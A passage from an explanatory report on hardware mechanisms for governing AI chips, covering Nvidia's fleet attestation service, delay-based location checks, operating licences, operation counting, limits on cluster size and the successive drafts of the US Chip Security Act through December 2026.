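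The customer supplies the location. According to NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging*, a page of the service's manual, operators use the agent's settings to assign each server to a "compute zone", which represents a region or data centre. Users can also edit the zone's GPS coordinates. As documented, an operator could enter coordinates in Kuala Lumpur for a server in Shenzhen, and attestation would still succeed because the GPU is genuine and its firmware is approved. A delay measurement would close this gap.

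Nvidia may have a delay check that these documents leave out. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, and the official's description from December 2025 was fairly detailed. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia still hasn't explained how it will verify location in audits. The service is good evidence that attestation works on a large scale, but until Nvidia explains its method, it is much weaker evidence for delay-based location.

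The service works with Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it doesn't cryptographically verify even the identity of a Hopper chip. This limit seems to come from the service rather than the chip, because the location demonstration showed that the H100 can attest.

Accounts differ on who receives the data. According to Nvidia's documents, the agents continuously send their data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Yet Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and can't identify smuggled chips on its own. The data may sit on Nvidia's servers while customers decide who can see the reports identifying their machines. Nvidia does call the data "customer managed", but it also says that it gathers anonymous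 information about faults from all installations, so it evidently receives some data.

Participation is becoming less voluntary. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use the service. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips these providers have and where those chips are, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there, so its plan resembles the mix of remote checks and inspections that CSET recommends.

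Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers, or what happens to a provider that refuses. The consequence of refusing matters most for smuggling, because a smuggler has no reason to install the agent voluntarily. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but these belong to customers who agreed to install it, and they are fewer than the several hundred thousand GPUs Nvidia runs in its own cloud.

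On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia late the previous year. Monitoring could have exposed this earlier only if the Malaysian customer had been expected to enrol those particular chips and someone had followed up when they didn't appear.

### From checking a chip to stopping it

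Location verification can expose smuggling, but it doesn't disable the smuggled chip. If it does expose smuggling, the government can prosecute the company that bought the chip, or Nvidia can refuse to sell that company more chips, but neither helps much if the company no longer exists. A location restriction, which Petrie and colleagues list as a possible use of flexHEG, would make the chip unusable unless it was close to a trusted landmark.

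The measurement result has to reach the chip in a form that the owner can't forge. There are at least two ways to do this. In the first, the landmark server times the chip's reply as before and, if the reply is fast enough, signs a short-lived certificate for that device key. The module checks the signature and lets the chip run until the certificate expires. A copied device key defeats this design too, because a laptop in Singapore could use it to obtain certificates and forward them to Shenzhen.

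The other way is for the chip to do the timing. It sends a random number to the landmark server, which signs the number and returns it, and the module measures the round-trip time. Copying the chip's key doesn't help here, because the reply needs the server's signature. But the owner controls the chip's clock. If the clock ran at less than a fifth of its normal speed, a 26 ms round trip to Shenzhen would appear to take 5 ms. This would break the rule that a chip can never look nearer than it is, even if nobody had stolen a key. The module would need a clock that the owner can't slow down, such as one inside the secure enclosure.

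Restriction also makes accidental failures more disruptive. If a broken cable slows the replies, a verifying system produces a list of chips to investigate, while a restricting system may shut down a data centre full of legally purchased chips. Designers could allow a grace period of several days, slow the chips down instead of stopping them, or accept slower replies. Each of these would also help smugglers. For instance, a chip with a 30-day grace period could run for a month in the wrong country before it stopped.

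The two approaches also differ in how they apply to chips that Nvidia has already sold. Verification can begin with a software update. If an owner refuses to install it, the chip's location can't be checked, but the lack of a response is informative if the register shows that the chip should be responding. A restriction delivered by the same update would have no effect on a chip whose owner kept the old firmware, because that firmware would let the chip keep running. The restriction would have to be in the chip from the day of sale, with rollback protection. It would also be hard to reconcile with Nvidia's assurance that its GPUs have no kill switches, whereas delay-based verification, as Transformer notes, doesn't need one.

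## Operating licences and limits on workloads

A location restriction stops a chip only if the chip can't show that it is in an allowed place. An operating licence is more general, because the issuing authority can let it lapse for any reason, such as a theft or a failed audit. Several proposals would require such a licence, including a licensing plan by Representative Foster. The proposals differ over who should sign the licences, but this makes little difference to what the chip has to do.

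### What is in a licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence that chipmakers could introduce through a firmware update. The licence is a small file containing one chip's identifier, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work) and the regulator's signature. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second.

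After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence in its memory and checks it. The licence's identifier must match the chip's, since otherwise an owner could use one licence on thousands of chips. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, and the allowance must be reasonable, for example not negative. The signature must match the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so nobody can replace it without forging the manufacturer's signature. If the licence passes, the chip records its number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. Every clock cycle lowers the meter, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

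The record of used licences has to be kept in memory that survives a loss of power and that the owner can't change. Ordinary flash memory isn't good enough, because the owner could copy its contents before using a licence and restore them afterwards. Petrie prefers the kind of one-way counter used for rollback protection, made of tiny fuses that can each change only once. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, 20 spare fuses last almost five years with 90-day licences and less than two years with 30-day licences.

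Alternatively, the chip could request each licence by generating a fresh random number, which the owner would forward to the authority. The authority would sign a licence for that number only. Old licences would then fail, so the chip would need no permanent record. A random number doesn't show which chip produced it, so the authority would probably want the chip to sign its request with the device key.

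### Dates and cycle counts

A licence with an expiry date needs a clock that the owner can't slow down or turn back, even while the chip is off. A licence that counts the chip's clock cycles avoids this problem, because an owner who slows the chip's clock makes the licence last longer but gets no more work out of the chip.

A cycle counter has the drawback of measuring use rather than time. A licence with enough cycles for 90 days of continuous work lasts 180 days if the chip runs only half the time. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could secretly leave chips idle to save up cycles, and suggest requiring reports of how much the chips have worked. An owner could also stockpile unused licences. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that the regulator issue a new licence only after the chip has attested that the last one is used up.

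### Why withholding a licence works when a stop signal doesn't

When a chip's licence runs out, the chip stops without needing a message that its owner could block. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the control that a train driver has to keep holding down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes it as the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. A government might prefer to leave chips alone and send a stop signal only in an emergency, but the owner controls everything that reaches the chip and could unplug the network cable or filter out the signal. The paper adds that the authority may not know where the chip is.

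It is also slow, because the chip keeps working until its current licence runs out. Shorter licences reduce the delay but need more renewals. For 100,000 chips in continuous use, the figures are:

| Length of licence | Renewals per year | Longest a diverted chip can run after its last renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | about 400,000 | 90 days |
| 30 days | about 1.2 million | 30 days |
| 1 day | 36.5 million | 1 day |

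Signing the renewals is easy. Even 1.2 million a year come to only about 3,300 a day, which one server could sign in seconds. Failed renewals are the harder problem. If one in 10,000 failed and stopped a chip, 90-day licences would stop about 40 chips a year and 30-day licences about 120.

Owners can protect themselves by storing the next licence in advance, but smugglers can do the same. A chip with a 30-day licence and another in reserve can run for up to 60 days.

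The 30 or 90 days also start at the last renewal, not at the theft. A smuggler can keep applying in the name of the registered buyer, and the authority will keep renewing the licence until it learns that the chip is gone. Petrie expects random inspections to reveal this. Location checks could reveal it sooner, so a licence seems much more useful with them.

An expired licence can slow the chip instead of stopping it completely. Ansari describes a version from Kulp and colleagues' RAND report in which an unlicensed GPU runs at 1% of its normal performance.

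### Isolated sites and forced updates

Some data centres keep their chips off the internet for security. These chips can still receive licences, because a licence is a signed file that anyone can deliver. In Petrie's simplest version, the owner emails a list of chip identifiers to the regulator, which sends back the licences. Someone can then carry them into the data centre on a storage device, four times a year for 90-day licences or twelve times for 30-day ones.

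Petrie and Aarne also suggest data diodes, which let data through in one direction only, so licences can get in but nothing can get out. This works for licences that name a chip and a licence number, but not for licences that must contain the chip's latest random number, because the chip has to send that number out first. A chip behind a data diode also couldn't prove that it had used up its old licences.

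In Petrie and Aarne's design, the licence also sets a minimum firmware version. If the licence requires version 12 and the chip runs version 11, the chip stops until its owner installs the update. Without this requirement, owners could ignore any update they disliked. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough for verification, because the chip's signed statement shows which version of the rules it has checked. Rules that the chip enforces need mandatory updates, so a workload limit that somebody may want to tighten later also needs an operating licence or some other way to force the update. An owner with a three-month licence could still ignore a new rule for up to three months, until the licence expires.

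### Making the switch hard to remove

A firmware licence depends on a few checks in one place. An attacker with physical access to the chip might bypass them by disturbing the supply voltage, as with secure boot. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across the chip. Each block generates its own random numbers, checks its own licences and controls a small but essential function, such as a switch that sends data left or right. When a block's allowance runs out, that function stops and the chip produces incorrect results. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

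In the main version of this design, the blocks store only the public key for checking licences, so they hold no secret worth stealing. Weight protection and location verification depend on a secret device key, and both fail if somebody copies it.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the estimate for each block leaves little margin. Smartcards and payment terminals need a lot of extra circuitry to resist voltage glitches and attacks that infer secret keys from power use. Attacks based on power use matter less for blocks that hold no secrets, but these blocks would still need protection against glitches. Even if each block needed four times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use about 2% of the chip's total, so this objection doesn't seem to rule out the design.

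Power cuts may be a bigger problem in practice. The allowance in each block starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. This leaves no stored record for an attacker to alter, but after a blackout every chip in the data centre needs new licences before it can work. Petrie suggests making licences valid for several days so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection, but this helps only the chips that stay on.

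Security blocks have to be built into a chip from the start, so chips already in use could get only the firmware licence, and their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making installation compulsory by law, or a condition for buying more chips or keeping the warranty. These measures would probably persuade a large cloud company to install the licence, but not a smuggler's shell company.

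### What a workload limit has to observe

A basic operating licence only requires the chip to count cycles. To limit particular workloads, the module has to find out what the chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne list five sources of information:

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model and the current state of the work | An attacker could fake what a separate monitoring device reads |
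| Instructions | Which calculations the chip should perform | The chip has to carry them out faithfully |
| Network traffic | Which chips work together and what they exchange | The monitor has to keep up with very fast links |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations, memory use and traffic | Manufacturers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering |
| Power use | The rough type of work, and whether other readings are plausible | Other heavy computing can look like AI training |

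Weight protection interferes with two ways of monitoring workloads. The confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs turns off the performance counters, and in 2025 Petrie and Aarne noted that it also blocked other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. A module that both protects weights and limits workloads would need its own access to this data from inside the protected area.

The module also has to infer the type of workload from its measurements. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against users trying to disguise their work. If such a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless jobs, a data centre running 1,000 of these jobs would have 50 false alarms. A module that verifies would report them to inspectors,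 while one that enforces would stop the jobs.

Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could keep changing a forbidden workload until the classifier let it through. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise expect it to be hard to catch a state by measuring power and similar signals. They think giving inspectors temporary access to the code would make this easier, because the inspectors could collect correctly labelled examples.

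In a more precise method, developers declare every operation, and the guarantee processor recalculates random samples to check that the chip performed them. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add 10 kilobytes per second to the full record, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte every second. A cap on the total number of operations needs far less information.

### Counting operations across many chips

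Petrie and Aarne's counting scheme assumes the module can already count the operations on its own chip. The scheme then has to add up the work of many chips without counting any of it twice.

In their example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and returns its result labelled with a total of 3,000 operations. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it counts its own operations twice and gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

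To avoid this mistake, each module keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that contributed:

1. The owner switches the chip off and on again to clear its memory. The module then creates a new identifier for the session and sets its own count to zero.
2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the module attaches its whole log.
3. The receiving module adds any entries missing from its own log. If both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

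If the two logs give counts of *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* for chip *i*, the total after combining them is:

total = Σ max(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*)

In the example, chip A's log contains 2,000 operations for A. The log returned from chip B contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. The combined log has the same two entries, so the total is 3,000.

A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange but would add a lot to short messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could combine the entries for groups of chips if necessary.

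During a long transmission, a chip could do uncounted work after sending its log and add the results to the end of the message. The log therefore includes an allowance for this extra work, and the module stops the transmission if the chip exceeds it. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't grow from chip to chip because the modules keep the highest count instead of adding the counts together.

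The scheme counts all work that could have influenced a result, which may be much more than the work that actually influenced it. If a chip serves customers for a month and then joins a training run without restarting, the whole month's work counts towards the new model. The count can also be too low, because it may miss work whose results nobody passes on, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

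### A cap of 10^26 operations

Restarting the chips clears the count, so a developer could stop just below the cap, save the half-trained model, restart and load it as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore restrict data from outside the system. An auditor could inspect the data and confirm, for example, that people wrote it. Alternatively, the module could compute the data's hash, and an auditor or a public blockchain would show that the same hash existed some months earlier. Small amounts could come in without either check as long as the module logged them.

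Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds could be enough for separate runs working in parallel, because the runs would have to exchange results constantly. Runs in sequence would need a delay of months.

In Petrie and Aarne's example, the cap is 10^26 operations and outside data has to wait three months. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs, one after another. They count ten restarts and at least 30 months of delay, but the first run has no wait, so there are nine restarts and at least 27 months of delay.

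The running time is added to that. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Each run takes about 29 days, and all ten take about nine and a half months. With the delays, the project would take roughly three years, almost four times as long as without the cap. So the argument still holds after the correction, although the cap only slows the developer down.

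A fixed cap on computation also becomes less strict over time, because better methods let developers get more from the same amount of computation. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a cap of this kind as part of a worldwide system for halting large training runs. They expect any fixed threshold to become outdated, so they suggest adjusting it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than earlier models needed. Changing the threshold on chips already in use would again require forced updates.

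### What no chip can see

The module can count calculations but can't determine their purpose. A model that designs proteins performs the same kinds of matrix multiplication whether its user wants a vaccine or a toxin. Petrie and colleagues add that the hardware can't identify who ultimately benefits from the work. It also can't track a model after it leaves the protected chips, when somebody might train it further or merge it with another one. Petrie and colleagues doubt that these changes would improve a model more than a tenfold increase in computation would, so they suggest setting the limits low enough to allow for that gain.

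A developer could also stay under a cap by dividing up a model. In a mixture of experts, several neural networks each handle some of the inputs and hardly need to communicate. Ten networks trained separately with 9 × 10^25 operations each would all stay under a cap of 10^26, despite using 9 × 10^26 in total. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse because each expert is smaller. They suggest lowering the cap to account for this and requiring developers to report basic facts about their training runs, so that a regulator could notice many similar runs happening at once.

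### Limiting the size of a cluster

A simpler option would be to limit how many chips can work together closely. AI chips exchange data during training over very fast links. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, compared with 64 for a high-end consumer graphics card. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two kinds of limit. The first is a fixed group of chips, called a pod, with fast links between its members but only slow links to chips outside it. The second is an adjustable cap on the total number of connected chips or the total bandwidth between them.

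Scher and Thiergart consider pods especially promising, and give the example of 128 chips. A pod's outside connection would be fast enough for the text that a model reads and writes, but too slow for the updates that chips exchange during training. At 1 megabyte per second, for example, it could carry 250,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, assuming about 4 bytes per token. Training a model with 100 billion weights across several pods might mean exchanging 200 gigabytes at a time, which would take more than two days. Loading a new model of that size would take just as long, and the connection would be much too slow for video.

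A guarantee processor could enforce a fixed pod by encrypting outgoing data so that only the listed chips can decrypt it, as it would with a model's weights. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably also work, if inspectors can visit and monitor the site. Neither method requires examining the developer's code. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips in small enough clusters could keep working without a licence.

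The main threat to this rule is training that needs less communication. In 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* described such training as possibly feasible, but substantially slower and more expensive. Ansari reports that startups have since trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (learned weights) over ordinary internet connections. In one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

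The exact limit therefore matters. Ansari describes a proposal that would allow pods slightly less than 1 gigabyte per second. At about that speed, exchanging 200 gigabytes takes 200 seconds, less than a tenth of a 38-minute interval, so the limit would hardly slow such a training run. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would still slow it. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models. Ansari found no quantitative study of which limit would stop large training runs without affecting other computing.

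### How close these mechanisms are to working

Ansari rates proposals like these on a four-point scale. Currently deployable means that products or working prototypes exist, and near-term means that only engineering work remains. Mechanisms that require research and development (R&D) are plausible but have no working prototype. Speculative ones are ideas without a clear way to build them. Many ratings depend on the version:

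| Mechanism | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Near-term, in software | Requires R&D, with strong tamper resistance |
| Attestation with renewable licences | Near-term, building on today's commercial security hardware | Requires R&D, if it has to resist states |
| Licences for large training runs | Deployable, as a legal duty to report | Requires R&D, if the chip enforces them |
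| Counting operations on the chip | No easier version rated | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | No easier version rated | Requires R&D |
| Limits on cluster size | Near-term, with equipment outside the chip | Speculative, inside the chip |

He rates remote disablement as requiring R&D technically but as speculative politically, because many states would object to it.

Some of these ratings may be too low. Ansari took the more cautious view where his sources disagreed, and he described confidential computing as limited to a single GPU, which is no longer true. But Al Ramiah and colleagues, who support the mechanisms, also acknowledge that those requiring hardware changes, in particular, may not be ready for deployment.

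The rating for licences on existing hardware fits Petrie's estimates from April 2024. He thought developers could produce a proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six, and that chips could start using it within a year. Twenty months after those estimates, Nvidia was still assuring customers that its GPUs had no kill switch, so engineering is probably not the main obstacle. Operation counting would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If licences came first, the authority would have to spend years basing renewals on inspections and owners' reports about their own work.

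## What the US chip-security bills require and rule out

The Chip Security Act, the hardware bill that has come closest to becoming US law, would require some method of checking that AI chips sold abroad haven't been diverted to countries such as China. It doesn't include operating licences or workload limits. As of 4 December 2026 it was not law.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced an almost identical bill, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447, with seven cosponsors from both parties, including Foster. Huizenga's drafts of July and August 2025 changed the bill considerably. The August draft, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), would have attached it to the annual defence authorisation bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee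 approved another version on 26 March 2026. Huizenga revised the text again in June 2026 in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| Version | Chips covered | Deadline for the first requirement | Accepted methods | Reports to the Commerce Department | Stronger mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills of May 2025 | Exports under four control codes | 180 days | Any that verify location | If a licence holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | Study within one year; Commerce must require those it finds appropriate |
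| Drafts of July and August 2025 | Same codes, if marketed for AI data centres | One year | Inspections, company certifications, signal checks, others | As in May 2025 | Study within two years; Commerce must require any it identifies |
| Committee version, March 2026 | Advanced AI chips sent abroad | One year | Inspections, company certifications, signal checks, others | Whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip wasn't diverted | Study within two years; Commerce may require them |
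| House amendment, June 2026 | Exports designed or marketed for AI data centres | One year, after a 210-day study | Same methods, which may vary by region and company | Commerce may require the March reports | Yearly studies from the second year; Commerce may require them |
| Final defence bill, December 2026 | Advanced AI chips sent abroad | Text not public | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | Text not public | Text not public |

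The four codes are 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, and 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers and other products. In the 2025 drafts, a seller might have escaped the Act by marketing a chip for another purpose. The June 2026 amendment exempts a chip on the basis of its purpose only if it is neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. The amendment also exempts chips inside the United States, and companies that manufacture chips without designing them.

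### Inspections, certifications and signal checks

The May 2025 bills allowed a chip security mechanism to be almost any software, firmware, hardware or physical safeguard, as long as it implemented location verification. The July redraft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) added three examples of how to verify location. Inspectors can count the chips at the site approved for them. A company headquartered in the United States can certify that all the chips are accounted for, if it keeps continuous and secure control of them. A landmark server can time the chip's replies. Commerce can also accept other methods that establish the location "with significant confidence".

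The June 2026 amendment calls the company's certification an attestation, but it is a declaration by people, not a statement signed by a chip.

Only the signal check needs a security module. An inspector can read serial numbers off the boards, and a company can certify its stock from its own records. Commerce could therefore carry out the Act without using device keys.

Under the 2025 drafts, a smuggler's shell company in Malaysia couldn't certify its own chips because it isn't American. The June 2026 amendment would let Commerce accept certifications from any organisation it considers reliable, although a condition in the same clause still refers only to American companies and their subsidiaries. The amendment would also let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could accept a large cloud company's certification but require signal checks for a new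 distributor.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's version lists "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, points out that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating objects. Smuggled chips would be missing from the owner's site, so an owner with enough warning might borrow similar chips for the day. An inspector would detect the substitution by checking each chip's device key, but not by only counting the chips.

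### When companies have to report

The May 2025 bills would require a company with an export licence to tell Commerce if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. This gives the company little reason to check its chips, since an exporter that never checks will rarely have anything to report.

The committee's version is much stricter. In the passage that Rehman quotes, Commerce must require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that stops responding would therefore have to be reported, which matters because a smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding than to respond from China. The June 2026 amendment undoes much of this by changing one word, so that Commerce must still issue a final rule, but the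 rule "may include" the reporting requirement.

The stricter duty could create a lot of work for Commerce, which would receive 1,000 reports if 1% of 100,000 exported chips stayed out of contact beyond the time allowed for repairs. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to add work for ten full-time employees at Commerce, costing $12 million through 2031. The estimate covers writing the regulations, processing licence applications, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports for Congress, but not companies' spending on the mechanisms.

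From May 2025 onwards, the bills also let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, but don't require it to. Rehman thinks they should require it. Signal checks would depend on such a record. The drafters seem to have been unsure about this provision. In August 2025, they asked in a bracketed note beside it what record the companies would have to help maintain.

### The disappearing study of stronger controls

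The original bills went further than location verification. They gave Commerce a year to study protection against tampering, workload verification, and methods to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. These methods would presumably include slowing or disabling a stolen chip. Commerce would also have to estimate each mechanism's effect on performance, its risk of new vulnerabilities, and the cost of defeating it on a large scale.

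If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within two more years. Under the May 2025 bills, Commerce could therefore have gone from requiring that chips can be located to requiring that they can be stopped from working in about three years, without another vote in Congress.

By August 2025, workload verification and the modification of illegally acquired chips had disappeared from the list. Protection against tampering remained, along with any other method that Commerce considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Commerce could still study ways to stop a chip under this last heading, but would no longer have to. (The August draft also gave Commerce two years to finish the study but only one year to report the results, a mistake that the June 2026 amendment corrects.)

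In the committee's version, Commerce "may" require the stronger mechanisms, where earlier versions used "shall". Rehman calculates that the requirement could take effect as late as four years after the Act becomes law. If the Act becomes law in December 2026, the basic checks would be due by December 2027, and any stronger mechanisms might not be required until December 2030. They would apply to chips at the time of export, so chips already abroad would not have to be changed.

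### What the kill-switch rule excludes

The July 2025 draft added a rule of construction, a clause that limits how officials and courts may interpret the rest of a law. Under the June 2026 wording, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a covered chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means restricting a chip by location. The rule is nearly the same in the 2025 drafts and the June 2026 amendment, so the committee's version very likely contains it too.

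The Act requires a form of location verification, one of the four jobs proposed for a security module, but the verification doesn't have to use the module. The rule excludes operating licences and workload limits because both can stop a chip from working. It would also exclude making a chip slow down without a licence, since that hinders the chip's capability. The Act neither requires nor excludes weight protection.

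A module that only counted operations and signed the total wouldn't hinder the chip, so the rule doesn't seem to exclude it, even though workload verification is no longer on the list of things to study.

The rule means that Commerce has no duty under the Act to require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, overstates this in *The Chip Security Act*, which presents the rule as an explicit ban on kill switches. The rule doesn't prohibit Nvidia from building one, and it doesn't clearly prevent Commerce from demanding one under some other power. The June 2026 amendment expressly preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, and the Congressional Budget Office notes that exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence that Commerce has no obligation to grant. Commerce might therefore be able to make a kill switch a condition of an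 export licence. An exporter could reply that Congress had signalled its opposition to kill switches, and it is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

### One chip before and after an update

In the signal check that the Act lists, a GPU in Kuala Lumpur might sign random numbers for a landmark server in Singapore. The chip otherwise works normally, wherever it is. If the replies stop, the consequences fall on companies. Under the June 2026 amendment, breaking the Act's rules counts as a violation of existing export-control law.

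The check must also avoid the rule's hardware exclusion, which in August 2025 covered any "hardware-based location verification mechanism". That wording was ambiguous for a signal check, which runs in software but depends on a key in the hardware. The June 2026 amendment excludes only mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware, so a check that uses the existing device key is clearly acceptable. Commerce would not have to require a new secure enclosure or a tamper-resistant clock for location checks.

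Suppose the manufacturer sends the same GPU a firmware update that makes the chip stop working after 30 days without a fast enough reply. The device key, the landmark server and the measurement are unchanged, but the chip now has a geofencing mechanism. The Act doesn't direct Commerce to require this update, but nothing in the rule stops the manufacturer from issuing it voluntarily.

Whether a chip stays within the rule therefore depends on its firmware, and the rule doesn't cover who may change it. The owner could refuse an update unless the chip already had a way to force it. Attestation would show that the firmware had changed, but not what the new version does.

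### Is the requirement feasible?

Trade associations had raised feasibility concerns before the Semiconductor Industry Association did so in March 2026. They argued that location verification needed to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before it became compulsory, and that many data centres had no outside network connection. Other industry groups warned that tracking would make American chips less competitive.

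The lawmakers who wrote the Act said in May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed, and Foster has since said that Nvidia privately agreed. In a reply that predates the association's complaint, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that Nvidia had called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". It considers the demand for global validation a trap, because companies can't validate a system at that scale without deploying it. It says isolated data centres could use inspections or certifications instead. On competitiveness, the group argues that without verification the United States must either restrict sales to whole regions or accept smuggling, which it says moved an estimated 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

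The supporters seem right that the basic measurement works, but the Fund promises more precision than it needs to. The Fund writes that a signal check can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), which is much harder than distinguishing Malaysia from China. At the speed of light in fibre, the reply would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time to sign it, so each data centre would probably need a landmark server nearby.

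The Act requires only techniques that are feasible and appropriate when it becomes law, and inspections have been tried before. The association's objection would be strongest if Commerce demanded signal checks everywhere within a year, which the Act doesn't require. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud providers also makes it harder to argue that no form of chip monitoring is practical.

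The June 2026 amendment gives the industry further protection. Commerce would first study which mechanisms are effective, technically feasible and cost-effective, then report to Congress within 210 days and publish proposed regulations within 270. With 30 days' notice to Congress, it could later waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left competition from uncovered foreign chips that existing powers couldn't address. These provisions largely address the feasibility objection, but they make it easier for Commerce to settle for certifications, which would do much less to expose a determined smuggler than signal checks combined with inspections.

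### Status on 4 December 2026

The committee vote in March came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the result as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. President Trump had not endorsed it.

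On 4 December, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that the Act had been cleared for the final defence bill. Her anonymous sources said House and Senate leaders had agreed, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last necessary approval the day before. They described the changes as minimal. The final text wasn't public, so it was unclear whether companies would have to report every failed check or only those Commerce asked about.

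Congress still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Location checks do not prevent such use.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

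Foster has wanted a stronger measure since 2025, when he proposed preventing unlicensed chips from starting. The bill he cosponsored that May didn't require this. Its closest provision was the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, and Huizenga's redrafts removed that study.

Foster plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027. Infobae reports that it would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before going online. The kill-switch rule wouldn't prevent this, because the rule affects only the interpretation of the Chip Security Act, and Congress can still require licences in a later law.

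Foster may have more influence next year, since his party won control of Congress in November. But supporters have defended the Chip Security Act partly by promising that location checks can't affect how a chip works, and they couldn't promise that about a licence that stops the chip.

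## What one module could share, and what sharing saves

The Chip Security Act requires only location checks, and Foster's planned bill would add operating licences. If weight protection, location checks and licences all need secure hardware, building it three times seems wasteful. An Institute for Progress essay, written by one of the flexHEG report's authors, describes a single set of chip mechanisms that could do all these jobs and also limit training. But "one module" can mean several things, because two jobs can share some parts of a module and keep others separate.

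### Five things to share

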